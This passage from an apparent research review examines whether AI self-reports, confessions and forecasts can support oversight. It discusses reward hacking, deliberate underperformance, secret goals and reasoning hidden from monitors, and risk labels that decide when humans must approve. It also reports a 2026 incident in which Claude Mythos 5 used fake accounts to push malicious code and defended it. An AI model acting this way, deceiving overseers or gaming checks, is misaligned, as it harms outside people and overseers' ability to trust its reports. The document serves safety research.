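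The new tests may also have been easier. The sycophancy test includes only cases where the assistant behaves consistently over repeated attempts. Of 1,721 cases in which the original assistant gave in to the user, the retrained one consistently gave in on 44% and consistently held firm on 8%. The rest became ambiguous or unstable, so a test built from the new transcripts would leave them out. If those cases were harder to judge, monitors would score better without getting better at detecting sycophancy.

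The assistant became easier to monitor, but its behavior did not improve much. On ImpossibleBench tasks where one test was wrong, its rate of reward hacking fell from 9.1% to 6.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. On tasks with contradictory tests, the rate fell more clearly, from 3.3% to 0.9%.

Training the observer changes the assistant, so training the assistant could also change the observer. The researchers therefore advise developers not to use the observer's reports as a training signal for the assistant, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Developers can still use the reports to find problems, as long as they correct those problems using other evidence.

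### Rewarding confessions

Confession training also tries to keep a model's reports from affecting the reward for its work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which presents work by Joglekar and colleagues, describes tests on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering a user, the model receives a system message requesting a confession, in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, whether it followed each one, and anything it was unsure about. A separate judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score affects only the reward for the confession, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating and earns another for the admission.

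OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke instructions in half the cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations. If it broke them in a tenth of cases, it failed to confess 44%. OpenAI attributes nearly all of these failures to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not notice its mistake.

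A more demanding experiment used a weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The model had to write sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence of some other length, which often fooled the judge. It could presumably have fooled the judge in its confessions too. Yet its confessions became more accurate during training, and it eventually admitted nearly every failure.

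Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this happens because honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward. Even if the judge accepts false denials half the time, the model does better by confessing if the judge accepts honest confessions more often than that. Convincing the judge should be easy when the model can point to the exact line of code where it cheated.

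The argument is weaker for misconduct that is hard to recognise. A commenter on the post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that the claim "this is fine" can be as hard to check as the original work. If the judge cannot find the flaw, it will accept a denial nearly every time, and the model gains nothing by being honest. The commenter still expects confessions to help with blatant cheating, particularly while models are bad at predicting which lies will go undetected.

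Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say that it had broken an instruction, instead of saying that it was unsure whether it had. The model may therefore have become more thorough or decisive without becoming more honest. To measure honesty, researchers would need cases in which the model lies in its confession before this training.

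On one test, the confessions appeared to get worse. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to underperform. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say outright that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but an overseer needs to know the motive to tell deliberate underperformance from an ordinary mistake.

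Confessions may also miss problems that the report format doesn't cover. In tests by Barak and colleagues, a monitor given the model's confession often did worse than one given its chain of thought, though the confession helped in some cases. Many of these tests involved detecting whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, which a list of broken instructions may not reveal. Unlike chain-of-thought monitoring, confessions still work when the model answers without writing out any reasoning.

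The judge does not need the right answer to grade a confession, so developers could add confession training to any task they already use for reinforcement learning. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues proposed doing this across all the tasks used to train production models, but said it still had to be tested at scale. Because a confession comes after the answer, an overseer could not use even a perfect one to decide which run to watch.

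### Learning to admit small mistakes

*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that a very small amount of training could make a model much more willing to disclose a secret. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the assistant answers a school-level question and then truthfully says whether its answer was right. Half of the answers are wrong. In one exchange, the assistant gives "apoptosis" instead of "necrosis" as the term for cell death from injury, and admits the error when asked.

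They then gave the model tasks with a secret goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, or sharing the user's location with an outside address. They told it to keep the goal confidential. After each task, the researchers asked whether it had a secret goal. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 if a method flags every bad case and nothing else, and 0 if it finds none. The original model always denied having a secret goal and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98 and almost never confessed to a goal it did not have. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

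These results measure willingness to disclose more than self-knowledge, because the secret goal was written in the model's instructions. Li and colleagues report that an outside monitor scored 0 on three of the four tasks, but they did not show it those instructions. A developer who can read the instructions doesn't need the model to disclose the goal. The model also reported what it had been told to do whether or not it had done it, and it carried out the secret goals as often as before.

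Some of the improvement may have come from the model becoming less likely to obey system instructions, which include orders to keep a secret. When system instructions conflicted with user requests, the trained model followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but was not the main cause.

Other experiments help explain what the model learned. When it was trained only on the admissions, and not to make the mistakes, it no longer revealed any details of its secret goals. Another test used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its wrong answers false had little effect on its honesty about secret goals, but training it to call them true, as it believed, restored much of the original effect. The method therefore seems to teach the model to say what it believes, while observer training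 is meant to make what it says correct.

The comparison with the observer may understate what honesty training can do, because the honesty-trained Qwen learned from answers written by an Anthropic model. Examples based on Qwen's own false statements might have worked better.

The wording of the question still mattered after training. Asking about a secret goal worked well, but two questions about harm scored only 0.32 and 0.55. This may be partly because some of the goals, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to call themselves harmful or unsafe, much as released models forecast zero when a question describes misconduct bluntly.

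Developers can avoid changing the working agent by training a separate copy to answer the questions. When Li and colleagues did this with transcripts from the original GPT-4.1, the score on the main question fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. But the copy was more easily misled when the instructions included an innocent cover story. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in a small add-on to the model. The add-on stays off while the model works, so training it cannot change the model's ordinary behaviour.

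### Models with hidden aims

None of these results shows that the methods would expose a model that had acquired a harmful aim in training. The observer study did not test such models, and the secret goals in *Spilling the Beans* came from instructions. Li and colleagues point out that a model might pursue an aim it acquired in training without being able to describe it, and making such a model more willing to confess would not help.

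An observer built into a model with a harmful tendency could also fail to detect that tendency. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues, who trained some models to be fixated on Italian food and others on military submarines, then built an activation oracle from each kind. Each oracle detected the other fixation but tended to miss its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models trained to keep a secret word. Developers can build an oracle from an earlier, safer version of the model, but they can't do this for an observer that shares the assistant's current weights.

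Researchers often test such methods on models trained to lie, but these may be poor substitutes for models that actually lie. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?* examined seven families of such models and found only limited evidence that most of them held beliefs contradicting what they were trained to say. If a model has no such belief, a truthful observer might report no lie, and researchers would wrongly count that report as a failure.

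Lies that developers trained into a model for their own purposes may be a better test. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3 models, which often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they appear to contain the correct information. The observer's base model comes from the same developer, so researchers could check whether it also makes such false statements and then ask the observer about this behavior.

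## Experiments in which forecasting and behaviour affect each other

An overseer measures a forecast's accuracy by comparing it with what the model then does. This comparison can mislead in three ways. Asking for the forecast can change what the model does next. Training a model to make forecasts can change the behaviour it is learning to predict. And if developers reward a model for reporting no problems, it may learn to report fewer of them without behaving any better.

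### Asking for a forecast

Asking people to predict their own conduct can change it. In *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction*, Steven Sherman (1980) asked one group to predict whether they would spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity if asked. About 48% predicted that they would, and about 31% of the group agreed when the real request came. In a comparison group that had made no prediction, about 4% agreed. The predictions were about 17 points too high for the group that made them and would have been about 44 points too high for the comparison group.

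The effect could also make people less willing to do a task. When Sherman asked people whether they would write an essay against their own views, they tended to predict that they would refuse, and then refused more often than the comparison group.

A language model can react to its own forecast only if the forecast is in the text it reads, so researchers can remove the effect by asking for the forecast in a separate conversation. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with and without this separation. Each model answered a questionnaire about a particular kind of conduct, for example by rating its agreement that it intended to turn over cards carefully in a game of risk. It then did the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one with the same settings. The prompts contained no instruction to act consistently with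 the answers.

The other three tasks tested whether the model went along with other people's views, how it reported its confidence, and whether it linked social groups with stereotypes. For each model and task, the researchers varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the policy described in the questionnaire. They correlated the model's statements with its behaviour across about 54 conditions. The last column of the table compares behaviour in the two arrangements.

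| Task | Statements and behaviour, same conversation | Statements and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one arrangement and the other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Honesty about confidence | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between statements and behaviour disappeared when the models could not see the questionnaire. They answered the questionnaire fairly similarly in both arrangements (correlation 0.59), so the change was mainly in their behaviour. On implicit bias, models that more strongly stated an intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers, whether or not they could see what they had said.

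The correlations behind these averages differed widely between models. When the conversations were separate, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation pooled over the tasks. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The two arrangements differed only in whether the questionnaire and the model's answers were in the conversation, so the sycophancy result is good evidence that this text affected behaviour. But the text contained a description of a policy, questions about it and the model's replies, and any of these could have caused the effect. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that models tend to adopt a policy when asked to evaluate it. To isolate the effect of forecasting, researchers would also need runs in which the model reads the same description but answers no questions about itself.

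The study also does not reproduce Sherman's main finding, which was about how often people agreed to help. If answering the questionnaire made a model 20 percentage points less sycophantic in every condition, the correlation would stay the same. In the separate conversations, the model does the task without seeing any questions, so these could serve as the comparison group, but the researchers analysed correlations instead of average rates. The results therefore do not show whether predicting good conduct makes a model more likely to behave well.

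General statements seem to have little effect on behaviour. When Kocielnik and colleagues replaced the specific questions with a standard personality questionnaire, the answers barely predicted behaviour, even within the same conversation. On the three tasks other than implicit bias, the best correlations were 0.06 to 0.07.

An overseer who tests forecasts in the same conversation as the task could therefore greatly overestimate how well they will work elsewhere, for example in choosing which tests to run before release. If the overseer plans to ask at the start of every task, the same-conversation result is the relevant one, but asking could also change the agent's behaviour. The agent could tamper less if it treats "I will not" as a promise, or more if the question gives it the idea. The overseer could measure the effect by leaving the question out of a random share of runs and comparing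 the rates of tampering with and without it.

### Training on a record of past behaviour

Like the observer's training answers, any record of a model's past behaviour goes out of date if training on it changes that behaviour.

Blandfort and Pawar measured this in the fine-tuning part of their study. They chose the tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question, which varies a lot between models. They measured it as the difference between how often a model affirms a behaviour when "yes" is the affirming answer and how often it does when "no" is. Each training example showed the model several questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes" to. The correct reply was the model's measured rate, such as 83.

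The researchers then tested the trained models on 40 question categories excluded from training and measured the models' behaviour again. The table gives correlations, except for the last column, which shows how far the tendency itself moved on average, on a scale where 1 is 100 percentage points.

| Model | Forecasts and behaviour before training | New forecasts and new behaviour | New forecasts and old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
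|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a trained model's self-descriptions partly reflect how it behaved before training, and they give Llama as the main example. Their figures, as labelled, support this conclusion for Qwen but not for Llama. Qwen's forecasts matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed the most, yet its forecasts matched its new behaviour better than its old. A developer who checked the forecasts only against the record of the old behaviour would have overrated Qwen's self-knowledge and underrated Llama's.

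Training can also improve forecasts by making the model easier to predict. On a test of demographic bias in decisions, the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But the average behaviour of other models also predicted Llama's behaviour better, by 0.13, because training had made Llama more typical. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore come from the change in behaviour. For Gemma, the corresponding figures were 0.41 and 0.12, which leaves a larger gain that more typical behaviour cannot explain.

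Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, which teaches a model to predict small properties of a single answer, and the forecasts improved only on that kind of question. Llama's accuracy on such questions rose from 46% to 74%, compared with 43% for always giving the most common answer. But the average correlation between its forecasts and its behaviour on the main tests rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Developers therefore cannot use success at predicting single answers as evidence that a model can forecast its rate of misconduct.

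### Explanations that follow the current model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that training a model on out-of-date answers does not necessarily make its explanations out of date. They recorded Qwen3-8B's answers to multiple-choice questions with and without an added hint, such as "Hint: A". They then trained it to say whether removing the hint would change its answer and, if so, to what. A second task used moral verdicts on Reddit posts, and a third used refusals. In both, the removable cue was a system prompt.

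Suppose the original model answers A with the hint and B without it. The training example teaches it to say that its answer would change to B if the hint were removed. If training also makes the model stop following the hint, it answers B both times, and the correct explanation is that removing the hint would not change its answer. The training data never included that explanation for this question.

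To limit such changes, the researchers added a penalty on behavioural drift. Training minimised

*L* = E[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + *λ* E[KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))],

where E stands for an average over the training data. The first term falls as the model *p* gives a higher probability to the recorded explanation *e* when it sees the question *q*. The second compares its probabilities for an ordinary answer *y* to an input *x* with those of the original model, *p*₀. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they move apart. The weight *λ* was 1 in the main experiments, and setting it to 0 removed the penalty.

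The penalty reduced drift but did not eliminate it, so for some new test questions the correct explanation differed between the original and trained models. In these cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behaviour rather than its original behaviour 79% of the time on the hint task, 82% on the moral verdicts and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, behaviour drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

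Guo and colleagues also checked whether the new behaviour had simply become easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. On the hint task, this copy explained the changed model's behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, while the changed model did so about 88% of the time. This is stronger evidence of privileged access than a comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, because the copy and the changed model both started out as the same Qwen model.

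The explanations also reflected behaviour that the model learned from other training. The researchers added nonsense questions with arbitrary correct answers to the training data, but no explanations for them. Afterwards, the model correctly explained the effect of a hint on 90.5% of these questions. Its explanations also matched changes caused by more realistic data, including warm, empathetic replies of a kind known to increase sycophancy. If this holds for other behaviour, developers could train a model to explain itself alongside its ordinary training and ask it what had changed, without collecting new explanations at every step.

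### Why the two results may be compatible

The drift penalty is one likely reason for the difference. Blandfort and Pawar appear from their description to have trained on forecasts alone, and when Guo and colleagues did the same, they also got out-of-date explanations. A model can learn to describe itself correctly only if most of its training answers are still true of it. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues kept replacing the answers during training so that a fixed share always matched the current model. Explanations followed the current model when this share was at least 70%, but their accuracy collapsed when it was 60% or less.

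The questions also differ in how many inputs they cover. In the hint task, the question contains the complete input, so the model can work out what it would answer now. A forecast of how often it says "yes" covers many inputs. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the network contains such a rate, so training can only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number. A memorised number would go out of date when the model's behaviour changed, but an answer worked out afresh would not. Llama's results fit this account poorly, since its forecasts of a rate did follow its new behaviour.

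The training method may matter too. Blandfort and Pawar used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Guo and colleagues found that explanations followed the current model only when this added set was fairly large. Their account predicts that the effect should weaken as behaviour drifts further from the training answers. Higher learning rates increased this drift but strengthened the effect, which is evidence against the account.

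Both studies imply that developers should measure behaviour again after training and score forecasts against the new results. They could then retrain on those results, though the earlier fixed-point calculation suggests that repeating this converges only if each round changes behaviour less than the last. A drift penalty may not be enough to stop the model changing, since observer training used a similar safeguard and still changed the assistant, though that change made it easier to monitor.

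### Rewarding agreement between words and conduct

Developers could skip the recorded answers and reward a model when its description of itself matches its behaviour. But the model can make them match by changing either one. If it says it never helps with discrimination but does help, it can stop helping or weaken the statement.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, let the developer choose which side changes. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to state its rule for a category of request, such as requests involving hate speech, and separately had it answer a request from that category. Eight copies of the model, each prompted with a different moral outlook, judged whether the answer followed the rule, and their average score was the main reward. The training loss was

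*L* = *λ L*(behaviour) + (1 − *λ*) *L*(explanation).

With *λ* = 0, the reward changes only the stated rules, and with *λ* = 1 it changes only the answers. In both cases, the researchers added a penalty to keep the other from changing. With *λ* = 0.5, both the rules and the answers can change.

To test whether the rules had become more useful, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict the model's response to 400 borderline requests, with and without seeing the rule. The table shows how much seeing the rule improved the predictions, as a share of the largest possible improvement. In another test, Gemini wrote requests that the model would refuse according to the rule, and the last column shows how often the model refused them.

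| What the reward could change | Agreement score from the judges | Improvement in Gemini's predictions | Requests refused as the rule said |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated rules | 0.84 | +81% | 92% |
| Both | 0.86 | +66% | 91% |
| Answers | 0.77 | −29% | 62% |

Before training, the rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse (−9%), and the model refused only 36% of the requests that, according to its rules, it would refuse. Changing the answers cut successful attacks on a standard safety test from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from about 1% to about 10%. The model's rules then worsened Gemini's predictions more than before, even though the judges saw fairly good agreement. An overseer who saw only the agreement scores would not know whether the model had become safer, easier to predict or both.

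In one example, a user asks for help screening university applicants for "cultural fit", including whether minority applicants might struggle with the university's traditional values. The original model states a rule against promoting discrimination but offers to help. It refuses after training on its answers. After training on its rules, it still offers to help, but the rule it states now bans only extreme content, such as instructions for suicide or making explosives. The judges give both trained versions full marks.

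The version trained on both sides refuses the request, but its rule mentions only graphic and sexual violence. Nobody could have predicted the refusal from that rule, yet the judges again give full marks. They were checking whether the answer was compatible with the rule, which is easier to achieve than writing a rule from which the answer can be predicted.

The results were better when the model's statements could be checked exactly. Pres and colleagues taught a model to produce sequences of heads and tails for named coins, each with its own bias, and then rewarded it for stating biases that fitted its own sequences. They tested it on ten coins held out of this second stage, comparing the biases it stated with those measured in its sequences. The stated biases accounted for 0.64 of the variation in the measured ones, up from 0.24. A forecast of tampering is more like this experiment than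 like a written rule, because the overseer can score a stated probability against a count of how often the model tampers.

### Separate internal directions for saying and doing

If the same internal process produced a model's statements and its behaviour, changing one would usually change the other. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added the same chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, a method called steering, while it answered a questionnaire about risk and while it played a game in which it could win more by risking a loss.

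Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people or broad personality types changed the models' self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 corresponding combinations of method, model and game. An effect counted only if it was much larger than that of random directions. Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports.

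Directions built from direct instructions, such as to take maximum risks, seemed to affect both the model's statements about itself and its behaviour. But when the researchers removed cues such as a general preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. They also combined a direction for statements with one for behaviour, which usually shifted both the same way. When they reversed the statement direction, the two shifted in opposite ways in 77% of cases, so a model could describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

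The experiment covered one trait, in games involving single decisions. It shows that researchers can make a model's statements and behaviour diverge, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. But the earlier questionnaire study found a similar split without changing the models' internals. When the researchers gave models detailed characters to play, the models described themselves more consistently across conversations, but their behaviour did not come to match the descriptions. Changing an agent's character to make its forecasts more cautious may therefore not make it act more cautiously.

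Training may be able to create a link between a model's answers and its explanations that released models lack. Guo and colleagues copied pieces of internal activity from one hint question to another and measured how far each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. If the two rely on the same processing, copies that shift one should shift the other. The correlation between the two shifts was 0.20 in the original Qwen, 0.53 after explanation training without the drift penalty, and 0.89 with it. Kocielnik and colleagues propose evaluating methods that reward self-consistency on whether they create such a link, as well as on whether the outputs agree.

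### Rewarding clean reports

The risk is greater when developers reward a report for its content instead of its accuracy. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses 1 point whenever it reports that it cheated. Honest work passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, cheating and admitting it earns 0, and cheating and denying it earns 1. Without the penalty, the agent would earn 1 point for cheating whether or not it admitted it. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to lie but does not make honest work the best option.

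Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that penalising a model for written reasoning that a monitor flags can teach it to hide its intentions while it continues to misbehave. Self-reports may be even easier to distort in this way. A false report written after the task need not affect the work, whereas hiding part of the reasoning may make the work worse, because a model often needs its reasoning to do the task.

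Developers can create the same pressure without an explicit penalty. If they train several versions of an agent and release the one that forecasts the least misconduct, they may select the version that understates its risk the most. Confession training rewards the agent's report separately from its work to avoid this pressure.

*Self-CTRL* provides newer evidence about self-reports, although it rewarded agreement rather than clean reports. In early attempts, Pres and colleagues found that models often ended up reporting that they followed a principle such as "be safe" in every situation. Almost any answer can be compatible with such a rule, so the model could earn the reward without revealing to an overseer when it would refuse. In response, the researchers asked for specific conditions and used judges with conflicting outlooks, who should disagree about vague rules.

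These measures worked better for some models than for others. Qwen3-8B complied with most requests from the start, so its behaviour rarely tested its rules about refusing. Vague and precise rules received similar scores, and its explanations became only slightly more useful for prediction. A coding agent that rarely tampers would pose the same problem, because a forecast of "almost never" would match nearly every run.

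None of these experiments penalised a model for forecasting a high risk of misconduct and then checked what it did. Researchers could test the effect of such a penalty by training two copies of a coding agent on the same tasks and penalising only one for forecasting a high risk of tampering. They would count tampering by both copies from logs that the agents cannot edit. If the penalised copy forecast less tampering but tampered as often as the unpenalised one, the penalty would have changed only the forecasts.

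## Self-assessments in deployed systems and incident reports

Records of agents at work cover long runs and unplanned situations, whereas experiments on self-assessment mostly use short tasks that researchers chose in advance. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, says the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use.

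Real use also reduces the problem of models recognising a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports its pre-release tests, found that in 43% of audit transcripts the model's awareness of being tested was linked to a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little detail on how those choices changed. Models can also mistake real work for a simulation, and OpenAI found signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

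However, these records have no comparison group. If an agent predicts low risk and then behaves well, nobody knows how it would have behaved if it hadn't been asked for a prediction. The records may also be incomplete. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff noticed the gap while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious, but the Claude model reviewing a transcript might overlook the same things as the Claude model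 that produced it.

### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case is an AISI test that affected real people. AISI challenged seven models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and it deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that models took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

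In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods. After these failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the challenge and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the model defended it and tried again. The maintainer never accepted the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

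The record alone was not enough to explain why the model did this. In its notes, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure when the agent had understood that its actions were real. The original record showed only summaries of the model's reasoning, and one of them contained a refusal to continue, so a reviewer could have concluded that the agent had refused when it was still attacking. When AISI later reran the scenario with summarised reasoning, it saw similar refusals in 15% to 45% of transcripts, and it thinks they came from the model writing the summaries.

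Neither investigator was fully independent, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model. They shared findings with each other, and AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

### Asking the model about the attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested what Mythos 5 understood by replaying the run from just before it submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary, because they can hold only a limited amount of text. The AISI researchers removed misleading words such as "personas" from Mythos 5's summary and added up to 16 clarifications, for instance that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with a simulator generating the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer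 and the rules.

The researchers ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. With all 16, it still went on to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25.

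An overseer might have stopped most of these attacks by asking the question separately and halting the run whenever the model predicted harm. This would have worked best when the summary already made the truth clear. Without clarifications, as in the actual incident, Mythos 5 usually answered incorrectly. The replay also included no harmless version of the task, so it can't show how often this check would halt harmless runs.

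Mythos 5's answers were judgements about harm. The gap between its answers and its conduct shows that an overseer cannot treat "this would harm someone" as a forecast of "I will not do it". It does not show that Mythos 5 would have forecast its conduct wrongly, because the researchers did not ask it whether it would attack. Earlier experiments on stated and actual conduct found similar gaps, but with much less at stake.

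Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in conditions where they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 showed a slight gap at most. A question that mentions harm may prompt a model to state a rule, whereas a question about the maintainer makes it judge the facts its plan depends on.

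Mythos 5's answers also depended on when it was asked. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked it about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help with the task. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. Claude Opus 5 read only the results of the model's actions and judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, evidence for a link in one, and neither in six.

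Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, because the model's bad arguments always supported the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that help finish the task, but they lacked the training data to test this. When asked to investigate, Mythos 5 still concluded in every run, after several turns, that the maintainer was simulated, while other models usually concluded that the maintainer was real. The investigation took place in a simulation, so it is hard to say what a careful model should have concluded.

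Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both. Those system cards were a kind of outside baseline and showed signs of the risk without anyone asking the model to predict its own behavior.

A second AISI test used 100 simulated security challenges to measure how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7–8%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 1% or less, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. In GPT-5.5's reasoning, the grounds for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might attack if these were smaller. Opus 5.5 mainly cited harm or the rules. The Astra figure is hard to interpret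 because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped its newer models do better, while AISI cannot rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45% of answers. Asking can therefore reveal a suspicion that the written reasoning leaves out, but the question can also create that suspicion by prompting the model to look for a hidden purpose.

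### Risk labels in coding agents

Some coding agents use a self-assessment in everyday work. The model labels the risk of an action as it proposes it, and the label helps decide whether a person has to approve. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, works this way for commands. In its 2025 versions, a label passes through these steps:

1. Cline's standing instructions tell the model to fill in a "requires approval" field for each command. The model should answer "true" for actions such as deleting files or installing software, and "false" for safe ones such as reading files.
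2. The model writes the command and the label in the same reply.
3. Ordinary program code reads the label and checks the user's settings. If the user has allowed only safe commands to run automatically, Cline runs a command labelled "false" at once and shows the user any command labelled "true".
4. The user approves or rejects the command, and the outcome goes back to the model, which uses it to choose its next step.

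The label has no effect if the user has chosen to approve every command, or to let every command run.

OpenHands is an open-source platform for building coding agents. In the software kit that its developers released in late 2025, the model can rate the security risk of its own actions as low, medium, high or unknown. A component called a security analyser passes the rating to a confirmation policy, which compares it with a threshold. If the policy requires confirmation, the agent pauses until a person accepts or rejects the action. Developers can change the threshold, require confirmation every time, or replace the analyser with one that ignores the agent's own rating.

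Much of the information an agent needs to rate a command is in the command itself, which another program could read equally well. The agent's extra information is mainly about purpose and context, such as whether a folder it is about to delete is a temporary copy it made earlier.

The harm from a wrong label depends on what would have happened without it. A "false" label removes a check for a Cline user who would otherwise approve every command, while a "high" rating adds one for an OpenHands user who would otherwise let the agent run freely. The earlier asymmetry between removing and adding scrutiny therefore applies differently to these two labels, even though they are the same kind of field. There seem to be no published hit rates or false-alarm rates for either product's labels in real use. Estimating them would require random audits of the actions that ran without approval.

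An honest agent can give a wrong label. It may not know that customers are using a database, or its summary of earlier work may repeat a mistake. Training that rewards finished tasks could also favour low risk ratings, since waiting for approval delays the work. If the model believes that its target is simulated, as Mythos 5 often did, it could honestly label an attack as low-risk. Nobody has tested this with the AISI scenario, but the agent gives its label in the middle of a task, which is when Mythos 5's answers got worse.

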